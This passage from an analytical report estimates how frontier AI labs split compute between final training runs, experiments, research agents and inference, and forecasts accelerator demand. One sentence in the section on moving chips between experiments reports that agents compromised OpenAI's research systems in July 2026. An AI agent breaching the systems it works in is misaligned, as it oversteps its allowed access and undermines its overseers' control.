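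None of these sources reports data generation separately. To generate data, a lab has a trained model write text or attempt problems, then trains a later model on the results. The chips do the same arithmetic as when the lab serves customers, but the cost counts as R&D.

### How much goes to final runs

To estimate what the final runs cost, Denain and Wu converted the training compute of each released model into money:

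cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on chips with the H100's peak speed takes about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Denain and Wu added up these costs and compared the total with the company's R&D compute spending over a period one quarter earlier, because a lab pays for a model's compute some months before releasing the model.

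| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The share of OpenAI's R&D budget that went to final training runs depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated the cost of that run from ranges for the cluster's size, the run's length and the price of an H100-hour ($1.50 to $3). The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, most of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs. Combining all the low values gives $130 million and all the high ones $1.2 billion, so GPT-4.5 alone could have taken from 3% to 24% of the R&D budget.

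MiniMax's higher share is uncertain because much of it comes from a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, close to the other two companies, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes experiments for Hailuo. The $141 million in spending is for the 12 months to September 2025, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives $142 million for just the last nine of them. If the second figure is right, the 12-month total must be higher and the share of final runs somewhat lower than 22.6%.

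Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to use a larger share of their compute for final training runs, because they can copy what has worked for the leaders and skip many experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to test it. If they are right, a lab that falls behind might need fewer chips for the same model, which would affect forecasts of accelerator demand.

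These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently. If final runs achieve 35% utilisation and everything else 20%, final runs that take 10% of spending would account for about 16% of the FLOP. But spending is the better measure for forecasting chip sales, because an inefficient experiment ties up a chip as much as an efficient training run does.

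### One large run and the whole fleet

A calculation from the hardware gives a similar result without using any financial reports. Suppose a lab wants to do a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, in 90 days. Each H100e has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and utilisation is 35%. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the lab needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 184,000 H100e

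The five frontier labs had between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100e each at the end of 2025. The run would occupy about 30% of the smallest fleet, SpaceXAI's, and 11% of the largest, OpenAI's.

The share over a full year is lower, because the run needs those chips for only three months. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e, and a run of this size would have taken 5% of the year's chip time. A lab could raise the share by doing several such runs in a row, but each would need a new design or new data to be worthwhile.

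OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was a larger run on a much larger fleet. It used 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of OpenAI's fleet at the start of 2026. If the run lasted five months and the fleet quadruples over the year, the run will have taken about 3% of OpenAI's chip time for 2026. OpenAI could then double the size of the run with only 3% more compute that year.

Dylan Patel's figures for Claude Mythos lead to the same conclusion. He says its pre-training used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so the run took at most 14% of that capacity while it lasted. At the average efficiency of Anthropic's chips, 200 megawatts is about 170,000 H100e. In two months at 35% utilisation, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ for all of Mythos Preview's training.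 Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but Patel thinks it used less power at any one time than pre-training. If he is right, Greenblatt's figure is probably too high.

Labs keep their runs this small partly for technical reasons. Dylan Patel points out that it is hard to put enough chips in one place or to coordinate a run across several sites. Reinforcement learning also has to proceed in steps, because the model learns from one set of attempts before it makes the next, and more attempts at each step don't always help. A lab with several gigawatts may therefore have no good way to use them all on one model.

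### Why experiments need so many chips

Small experiments use little compute but can be misleading. A change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and even carefully fitted scaling laws can give very different estimates of the best design for a run thousands of times larger than the experiments. Labs therefore repeat promising tests at larger scales before they commit to a final run.

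Experiments before a final training run can use more compute than the run itself. Suppose a lab tries 50 ideas at 1% of the final run's compute each, repeats the best ten at 10% each and does two rehearsals at 50% each. These tests use 0.5, 1 and 1 times as much compute as the final run, or 2.5 times in total. If the next final run uses five times as much compute and the lab keeps the same proportions, compute for tests also grows fivefold. If the lab also has more ideas to test, compute for experiments grows faster than compute for the final run.

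Large data centres make it possible for labs to routinely run experiments at scales once reserved for flagship models. Lee expects that by the end of 2027, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin will be capable of more than 225 training runs a month the size of the one for GPT-4, the best model of 2023.

Post-training requires further trials to find out which tasks teach a useful skill, how to score the attempts and how to mix coding with other subjects. A mistake may show up only after a long run. Reinforcement learning also needs more chip time than pre-training for the same amount of arithmetic. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for it, with a range of 5% to 20% in one place and 1% to 10% in another. At 10% utilisation, a trial needs two and a half times as much chip time as pre-training with the same FLOP at 25%.

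OpenAI showed in August 2026 how easily a lab can move chips between experiments. It had found early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities and restricted work on it to more secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the number of GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The number assigned to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models previously had about a quarter of the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

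The chips evidently had other worthwhile uses, which supports the weak version of the claim and suggests that delaying or cancelling one model would barely reduce a lab's need for chips, at least in the short run. A broader interruption in July had a larger effect. After agents compromised OpenAI's research systems, the company temporarily shut down a service its training depended on, and reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams adapted. Some of those chips may have been idle for a while.

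### Compute for research agents

Labs now also use a large amount of compute internally to run AI agents, which write code, start experiments, watch training runs and look for the causes of failures, often for hours at a time. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

OpenAI measures its researchers' AI use at the prices it charges outside customers. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's use rose from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August. It had reached $2,400 by November, when OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). This growth fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The median doesn't show how much the heaviest users consume, though they account for much of the total. Udinmwen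 (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day.

The agents that researchers use probably still take a small part of a lab's fleet. Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 researchers (an invented number) who each used an average of $5,000 of agent time a day, every day of the year. Their use would total $3.65 billion a year at list prices. Dylan Patel says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, the agents would need 73 megawatts, and at half that rate they would need 146. That is about 1.5% to 3% of a 5-gigawatt fleet.

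If agents' compute use kept doubling every month, this calculation would soon be out of date. Starting from 1.5–3% of the fleet, their use would reach all of it in five or six months. Growth will therefore have to slow soon, but a forecaster can't assume that the agents' share will stay negligible.

AI agents may add more to compute demand through the experiments they make possible than through the compute they use themselves. OpenAI reports that, among researchers who run experiments, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August. Its compute supply had also grown a lot, so agents may not be the only cause. OpenAI expects compute to limit research more as other obstacles disappear. If researchers no longer have to spend hours setting up each experiment, they will want to run more of them.

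Agents are much better at some parts of this work than others. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives a success rate of 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen reports 79% for checking training runs but only about 25% for complex code for serving models. Checking training runs well makes it easier to run more experiments, which increases demand for chips. Better serving code would reduce demand by letting existing chips handle more users. For now, the agents' strengths seem more likely to raise demand than to lower it.

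### Whether inference will take a growing share

Many people expect inference to take up a growing share of the labs' compute. A lab trains a model once, however many people use it, but every additional user needs more inference. Inference rose from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to nearly half in 2025. Research also has diminishing returns, which is why Dario Amodei expected research spending beyond half of the budget to be worth much less than the first half.

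Dylan Patel expects labs to use a growing share of their compute to develop better models, a view he calls "very non-consensus". He estimates that a megawatt of computing capacity usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and that a lab can now earn several times as much by using it to serve customers. As income per megawatt rises, a lab can pay for all its compute with a smaller part of its fleet. He thinks the labs and their boards will use the rest for model development instead of taking the profit, because they expect better models to be worth more than that profit. In his view, the main reason to serve customers is to pay for more training.

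The revenue figure in this argument is plausible. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so it brought in about $2.07 for each dollar it spent on compute. If a megawatt cost $10 million to $15 million a year, annual revenue averaged $21 million to $31 million per megawatt across the whole fleet. If only 40% of the fleet served customers, annual revenue was $52 million to $78 million for each megawatt that did.

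But the conclusion depends on how fast the lab wants to grow. To cover the cost of its present fleet, a lab must use at least this share of it for customers:

inference share = cost per megawatt ÷ revenue per megawatt of inference

If the fleet triples in size and the unit price stays the same, the share needed to pay for it also triples. The table excludes salaries, other costs, and money from investors.

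| Revenue per megawatt of inference | Cost per megawatt | Share needed to pay for the present fleet | Share needed to pay for triple the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $12.5 million | 25% | 75% |
| $100 million | $12.5 million | 13% | 38% |
| $75 million | $20 million | 27% | 80% |

The last row uses Dylan Patel's expectations for the end of 2027, when revenue would be $70 million to $80 million per megawatt and most compute would cost less than $20 million per megawatt. If compute cost close to $20 million, the lab would need to use slightly more of its fleet for inference than in the first row. His argument therefore works only if revenue per megawatt rises faster than the price of compute, or if investors pay for much of the growth. Investors may do so for some time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand.

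Investors could also object to the lost revenue. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel imagined a lab with about 20 gigawatts at the end of 2027 that wanted to raise training from 60% to 70% of its compute, which would take 2 gigawatts away from customers. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the lab would give up $200 billion a year. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the lab would have to cut prices to sell that much more inference. Anthropic has also described its plans to prospective shareholders. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI take over AI research, and the company believes it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

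Dylan Patel says the shift toward R&D has already begun. He reasons that Anthropic has kept adding more compute each month than the month before, while the revenue it adds each month has levelled off, so more of the new compute must be going to R&D. Anthropic's quarterly results for 2026 appear to support this strongly.

| Quarter | Compute spending | Revenue | Added revenue per added dollar of compute |
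|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion | |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion | about $3.10 |
| Third | nearly $10 billion | about $17 billion | about $1.20 |

Higher compute prices and lower customer prices could also produce this pattern. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter and cut its own prices. If the premium doubled the cost of that compute, Anthropic would have spent about $7.5 billion at normal prices. Without the price cuts, it would have earned about $17.6 billion. Added revenue per added dollar of spending would be about $3.20, slightly more than in the second quarter. The true premium is unknown, and the second quarter may also have included some expensive short-term compute. Still, we can't tell from these results whether Anthropic moved compute from customers to R&D.

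The evidence so far supports the usual view for OpenAI up to 2025 but is unclear for 2026. Dylan Patel's own figure of 40% for inference in 2026 matches the estimate for Anthropic in 2025, so it doesn't show a fall. He may still prove right if agents make research much more productive.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as inference. Dylan Patel expects most compute to go to running models forward, the same operation used to serve customers, but as part of training. Reinforcement learning, data generation and research agents all run models this way. Demand could therefore shift towards inference hardware while R&D takes a growing share of a lab's costs.

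The compute a lab uses for inference can grow rapidly even as inference's share of the total falls. If a lab triples its compute and cuts the share for inference from 40% to 30%, with the rest going to R&D, it has 2.25 times as much compute for customers and 3.5 times as much for R&D. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Dylan Patel argues that inference will become a bigger market than oil.

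## How much compute users of AI will demand

Even if training runs stopped growing, labs could need more chips every year, because more use of their models takes more inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that harder tasks usually need longer outputs, so the compute needed for each use can rise as models improve. A lab's inference compute therefore grows with the number of users, the number of tasks each user gives the model and the length of those tasks.

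Users' demand for compute is hard to forecast because it depends on what future models can do, what they cost and how quickly people change the way they work. Supply is easier to estimate, since analysts know roughly how many chips manufacturers have sold. One approach is to estimate how many tokens those chips could produce, and then how soon people will want more than that.

### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

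Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) presents a hypothetical in which every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 rack sold by the end of 2025 serves a single model, Kimi K2.6. These about 48,000 racks, with 72 chips each, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 is an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active.

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips must reread the model's parameters from memory, along with the cache of each user they are serving.

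Epoch AI assumes that each stage takes as long as the slower of two jobs, doing the arithmetic or moving the data. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, a GB200 rack serving B users at once needs about

prefill: B milliseconds, mostly for arithmetic

decode: 868 + 0.5B milliseconds, mostly for moving data

The rack takes 868 milliseconds to read 500 gigabytes of parameters 1,000 times at 576 terabytes a second. All the users on the rack share those reads, so serving more people at once reduces the rack time needed per token.

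Prefill leaves the memory connections mostly idle and decode leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, so operators overlap them, preparing one group's prompts while writing another group's answers. The arithmetic for both stages adds up to about 1.5B milliseconds, and the time for one round of requests becomes

the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 869 users. Beyond that point, arithmetic limits the rack's output to about 670,000 tokens a second, and adding users doesn't raise it. Longer prompts lower the number of users at which this happens, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. At 25,000 tokens, the number is about 130. Epoch AI also allows for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This helps when memory is the bottleneck.

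Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5 from a public SemiAnalysis collection. Kimi K2.5 appears to have the same architecture as the model in the calculations. The calculations best matched the measurements with chips at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lowered Epoch AI's estimate for a GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The lower figure is still an extrapolation, because the fastest measured runs used systems much smaller than a full rack.

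| Prompt length | Answer length | What it represents | Output tokens per second, all racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1,000 | General use | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 1,000 | A typical request from a coding agent | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 1,000 | A long coding session | 500 million |

Prompt length alone changes the estimate 40-fold. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a SemiAnalysis article that introduces a test of chips on agent work, long agent sessions now dominate commercial inference, which favours the lower rows of the table. But each prompt an agent sends is mostly a repeat of the previous one, and in the AgentX sessions more than 95% of the prompt is already in the cache. Epoch AI treated each request as new, so the estimate of 500 million is probably too low for this kind of work.

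The estimate also leaves out about 60% of the world's computing power and assumes that none of the included chips are training models. Dylan Patel thinks a lab typically uses 40% of its chips to serve users. If that were true of all chips, and the missing ones were equally good at inference, these two simplifications would cancel out. But older chips are worse at serving large models, so the true capacity is probably somewhat lower. It would be lower still for a model like OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI guesses is significantly larger than Kimi K2.6.

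### How many tokens people want

No one publishes a count of the tokens that users want from large models at today's prices. Epoch AI uses several stand-ins.

Google reported that its products process 1.2 billion tokens a second, a count that probably includes prompts. If there are eight prompt tokens for each output token, the products generate about 130 million tokens a second. Many of these are probably for search summaries, which don't need a trillion-parameter model.

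Exponential View, a research publisher, estimates that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. At the same ratio, output would be nearly 600 million tokens a second. The total combines tokens from tiny models with tokens from the largest, which can take a hundred or more times as much compute per token.

The range of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second comes from a third method, which looks only at software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. If prompts were 25 times as long as answers, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens a day from Kimi K2.6. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and in a mid-2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily.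 So the two ends of the range are

14 million engineers × 1 million tokens a day ≈ 160 million tokens a second

14 million engineers × 25 million tokens a day ≈ 4 billion tokens a second

Epoch AI rounds the first to 200 million. Both ends of the range describe what engineers might use if they all used AI as engineers do at two of the world's richest companies. The upper end is based on a spending limit rather than actual spending, and assumes that engineers who moved to a model about a fifth of the price of Claude Opus 4.7 would use five times as many tokens. The lower end divides Meta's use among all its staff, including people who don't write code. The survey is out of date, and the method leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer. The range is a reasonable guess at how large demand from software engineers could become.

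This method assumes prompts of about 25,000 tokens, so the best comparison is with the middle row of the supply table, where supply is 1.5 to 30 times demand. With short prompts, supply is five times the top of the demand range. With the longest prompts, the top of the demand range is eight times supply, although $300 would also buy fewer answers at that length.

### When demand would overtake supply

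If supply is R times demand, and demand grows by a factor of d each year and supply by a factor of s, the gap closes after

years = ln(R) ÷ ln(d/s)

Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, while the token totals from Google and Exponential View have both been growing about tenfold a year. If supply starts at five times demand, the gap closes in ln(5) ÷ ln(10/3.4), or about 1.5 years. We count from spring 2026, when Epoch AI collected the demand figures, because most of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would have been running by then. On these assumptions, demand overtakes supply in late 2027.

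Supply may be growing faster than that. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity for agent work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved more in memory and in the links between chips than in arithmetic, and agents with long prompts depend heavily on memory and those links. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes the index behind this result, which counts memory and communication as well as FLOP per second. The table repeats the calculation with both growth rates, starting each time with five times as much supply as demand.

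| Yearly growth in demand | Supply grows 3.4-fold | Supply grows 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| ×10 | 18 months | 25 months |
| ×6 | 34 months | 6 years |
| ×5 | 4 years | 19 years |
| ×4 | 10 years | never |

The result depends heavily on how fast demand grows. The faster growth in supply delays the crossing by only seven months if demand grows tenfold a year, but by 15 years if demand grows fivefold. The starting gap matters less. At the original growth rates, the crossing would come in under five months if the starting ratio were 1.5 and in just over three years if it were 30.

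Both growth rates are uncertain. The 4.6-fold rise covers a single year, and memory and chip-to-chip links may not improve as quickly in the next generation. The tenfold growth in demand is measured by counting all tokens equally. If a larger share of tokens comes from small models or cached prompts, the compute that users need will grow more slowly than the number of tokens.

A compute shortage can begin at the most popular labs well before total demand exceeds total supply. Anthropic was already rationing customers' usage in early 2026, when by this calculation the world had several times the capacity it needed. Anthropic held under a tenth of the world's working chips at the end of 2025, used less than half of those for customers, and served unusually long coding sessions.

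As AI use spreads, prices will probably rise before anyone loses access. Epoch AI expects people with valuable work, such as programmers, to pay more for the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller ones that match the best models of a year or so earlier. Demand at today's prices can exceed supply, but actual use can't, so growth in estimates of that demand is not a forecast of tokens served or chips sold.

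Demand could also fall short of supply. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an Epoch AI estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on frontier models. Running around the clock, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. If all 30 million software engineers used agents as heavily as OpenAI's research organisation did in August, at 3.1 days of agent work per human working day, their agents would work as many hours as 93 million full-time employees, or 13% to 66% of that capacity. Filling the rest would require heavy use in other professions, where agents are less established. On cheaper models, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents.

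### What revenue shows

Revenue measures demand better than token counts in one respect, because it includes only what people were willing to pay for. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the labs' run rates, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. OpenAI's rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Their combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5-fold in roughly the first eight months of 2026, from $30 billion to $105 billion.

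Anthropic's growth then slowed. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.95 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. That is $68 billion a year, barely above the run rate reported for the end of July. If revenue kept growing at the slower third-quarter rate, it would still increase almost fivefold in a year.

You and Bye describe two possible explanations for the surge. The first is that coding agents may have become good enough for widespread use around the end of 2025, producing a burst of growth that will fade as most programmers adopt them. Something similar happened with ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. The second is that each improvement in the models may open up another kind of work and start another burst. The third quarter fits the first explanation a little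 better, but one quarter at one company during a chip shortage is weak evidence. Growth has to slow eventually in either case, because if the two labs' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

Anthropic has committed itself to much more growth. Rijo puts its compute commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

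Converting revenue into tokens requires a price:

tokens = revenue ÷ average price per token

The price of tokens has been falling quickly. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) collects figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Between January and October 2026, the average price of a million tokens fell from $1.21 to $0.52 for closed models and from $0.28 to $0.084 for open ones. If a lab's prices fell as much as the closed models' did while its revenue tripled, it would have sold seven times as many tokens. Buyers also moved to open models, whose share of paid tokens rose from 32% to 70%, so the average price across all models fell even more, from about $0.91 to $0.21. Each dollar then bought more than four times as many tokens.

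Those extra tokens don't all need the same amount of compute. Open models are often cheap because they have few active parameters. The average price per token also falls when agents send long, mostly cached prompts, since providers charge less for cached tokens, which take little compute to process. Subscribers can use more tokens without paying more, though most of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling tokens directly.

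Profit margins further weaken the link between revenue and compute. Nicolas reports that Anthropic's prospectus shows $33.2 billion of revenue and $4.8 billion in costs of providing the service for the first nine months of 2026. That revenue is more than seven times the figure reported for all of 2025, while the cost is less than twice the $2.7 billion estimated for that year. One analyst, who also counts payments to cloud partners and compute for free users, gets a margin of about 65%, which implies a cost of about $11.6 billion, or about four times the 2025 figure. The definitions may differ between the two years, but on either count, a forecaster who assumed that Anthropic's inference fleet grew in line with revenue would have substantially overestimated the fleet's growth.

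### When efficiency reduces demand for chips

Better software and smaller models let a lab do the same work with fewer chips. Whether the lab then needs fewer chips in total depends on how much more work people ask for:

total compute = number of tasks × compute per task

Economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency the rebound. If the rebound is large enough to raise total consumption, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. For AI, total compute rises only if the number of tasks grows by a larger factor than compute per task falls. If each task takes a tenth of the compute, for example, the number of tasks has to grow more than tenfold for total compute to rise.

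Suppose that labs pass on the whole saving in lower prices, and that each 1% fall in price raises use by about ε%. When compute per task falls by a factor of k, use grows by k^ε and total compute changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1)

With a tenfold gain in efficiency and ε = 0.7, use grows fivefold and total compute halves. With ε = 1.3, use grows 20-fold and total compute doubles. The paradox therefore occurs only if ε is greater than 1. If labs keep part of the saving as profit, prices fall less and use grows less.

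The size of k is in dispute. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Chips become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so better models, better software and lower profit margins must account for the rest, roughly a tenfold fall each year. The number of tasks people do with AI would have to grow about tenfold each year just to keep the same number of chips busy.

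Some of that fall in price doesn't reflect a fall in compute. The price of a given level of performance drops at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition brings the price down. The slower rate is probably the better guide to how fast the compute required will fall in the long run.

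The tasks people use AI for also change. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines about 21,000 posted prices with benchmark scores for 2025 and 2026. The price of an unchanged model fell about 10% a year, and the price adjusted for quality fell by about half a year. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because the extra tokens used by reasoning models outweighed the lower price per token. The quality-adjusted estimate is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate of decline by two thirds of its original value.

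Zhu's result is compatible with the 13-fold decline because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to do something AI could already do, while Zhu tracks the price per task as buyers move to models that reason for longer. A company that sorts its email with AI can choose the cheapest model that does the job, so its compute per task falls quickly. But a company that uses AI to write software often chooses the newest model and gives it longer assignments. If most spending is on work like writing software, compute per task has fallen much less than 13-fold, and even modest growth in use would raise total compute.

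CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses the Jevons paradox to argue that cheaper AI leads people to spend more on it. Spending has risen as prices have fallen, but models have also improved, and people would have bought more of a better model even at the old price. Isolating the effect of price requires a sudden price drop without a matching rise in quality.

### DeepSeek and Nvidia

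The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 comes closest. The Chinese lab's reasoning model ranked second among the 105 that Epoch AI then tracked, at a fraction of its rivals' prices. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Nicolas, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors apparently feared that labs would buy fewer chips because use would grow by a smaller factor than compute per task fell.

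The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled in the year after the crash. Cutting a forecast of chip demand in January 2025 because of R1 would therefore have been a mistake.

This doesn't prove that cheap models caused the growth. Sales didn't grow faster after R1. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put growth at roughly sixfold in 2023, well above the rate since. Before R1 existed, buyers had already ordered many of the chips delivered in 2025, and the coding agents that pushed up demand from late 2025 sold because they were more capable. DeepSeek earns about $1 billion a year, around 1% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. This revenue understates how much its models are used,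 because its tokens are cheap and other companies can run its open models without paying it.

R1 may have raised demand for chips in another way, because DeepSeek published a training method that showed other developers how to get more from reinforcement learning. Reasoning models also write far more tokens per question than the models they replaced. If R1 did raise demand this way, the cheaper method increased compute per task in practice, and a calculation that held tasks constant would have wrongly predicted a fall in demand.

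A share price is a poor measure of accelerator demand. It reflects the profits investors expect from one company, and Nvidia could lose sales to Google's TPUs while total chip sales kept rising. Supply also limited sales in 2025, so weaker demand might have shortened the queue of buyers without reducing sales. Rental prices seem to have fallen until about August 2025 before rising in 2026. A temporary dip in demand would fit that pattern, but faster chips coming onto the market could explain the fall equally well.

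## Forecasting accelerator demand from lab behaviour

A lab can expand without anyone making a new chip. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained about 280,000 H100e, but the world's stock of chips stayed the same. A forecast of chip sales therefore has to cover all users at once:

new chips = growth in compute used by frontier labs + growth elsewhere + replacement of retired chips

Over short periods a fourth term matters too, the growth in chips that buyers have received but not yet installed.

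The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Total sales to date reached 20 million H100e by the end of the year, so chip companies must have sold about 13.3 million during it. If installation takes one quarter and the running stock also tripled, the five frontier labs added 4.7 million H100e, everyone else added 6.0 million, and the other 2.7 million went into the growing stock of uninstalled chips. Although the labs' combined fleet quadrupled that year, they accounted for only about a third of sales.

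Replacement hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out because they are small next to recent deliveries. If yearly sales have long grown by a factor of g and chips last L years, retirements as a share of sales are

g^(−L)

Forecasters can ignore replacement demand while sales are growing rapidly, but they need to include it once growth slows. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. If chips last four years and sales grow 2.5-fold a year, replacements make up less than 3% of sales. After several years of 30% annual growth, they would make up 35%, and if sales stopped growing, they would eventually make up all sales.

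### From H100e to chips and dollars

Labs' needs are easiest to add up in H100e, but chip companies sell chips and report dollars. The conversion takes two steps:

chips = H100e ÷ H100e per chip

spending = chips × price per chip

The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of speed and price, with the middle of its range for the GB200.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Price per chip | Chips per million H100e | Cost per million H100e |
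|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 0.32 | $12,000 | 3.2 million | $38 billion |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1.00 | $25,000 | 1.0 million | $25 billion |
| Nvidia GB200 (2024) | 2.53 | $37,000 | 0.4 million | $15 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | $4,000 | 1.5 million | $6 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | $4,100 | 1.1 million | $4 billion |

The same amount of compute can cost from $4 billion to $38 billion, depending on the chip. Part of the price gap between Nvidia's chips and the others is Nvidia's profit. Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 75% on its sales, while Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay partners to make them. If labs move from GPUs to TPUs, the world's compute can therefore grow quickly while spending on chips grows slowly.

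Prices are estimates, because chip companies rarely publish them. The best evidence for the H100's price is a statement by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that the company had sold 4 million chips of that generation for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Huang also said Nvidia had shipped 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Epoch AI's method, which divides revenue by estimated prices, gives 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. An error of that size is therefore likely even for Nvidia, which discloses more than other chip companies.

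Because chips improve every year, the growth rate also depends on whether demand is measured in chips, computing power or spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. If total sales follow the same pattern, 2.5-fold growth in H100 equivalents (H100e) means 1.6-fold growth in the number of chips. It also means roughly 1.9-fold growth in spending, since chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom's TPU shipments rose by about 65% in units, to 800,000, but doubled in H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

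Chips are also only part of a buyer's spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. If the gigawatt refers to computing equipment, it supports about 480,000 GB200s, which cost $18 billion, a little under half the total. The rest pays for other parts of the servers, networking, buildings and power equipment.

### How fast sales are growing

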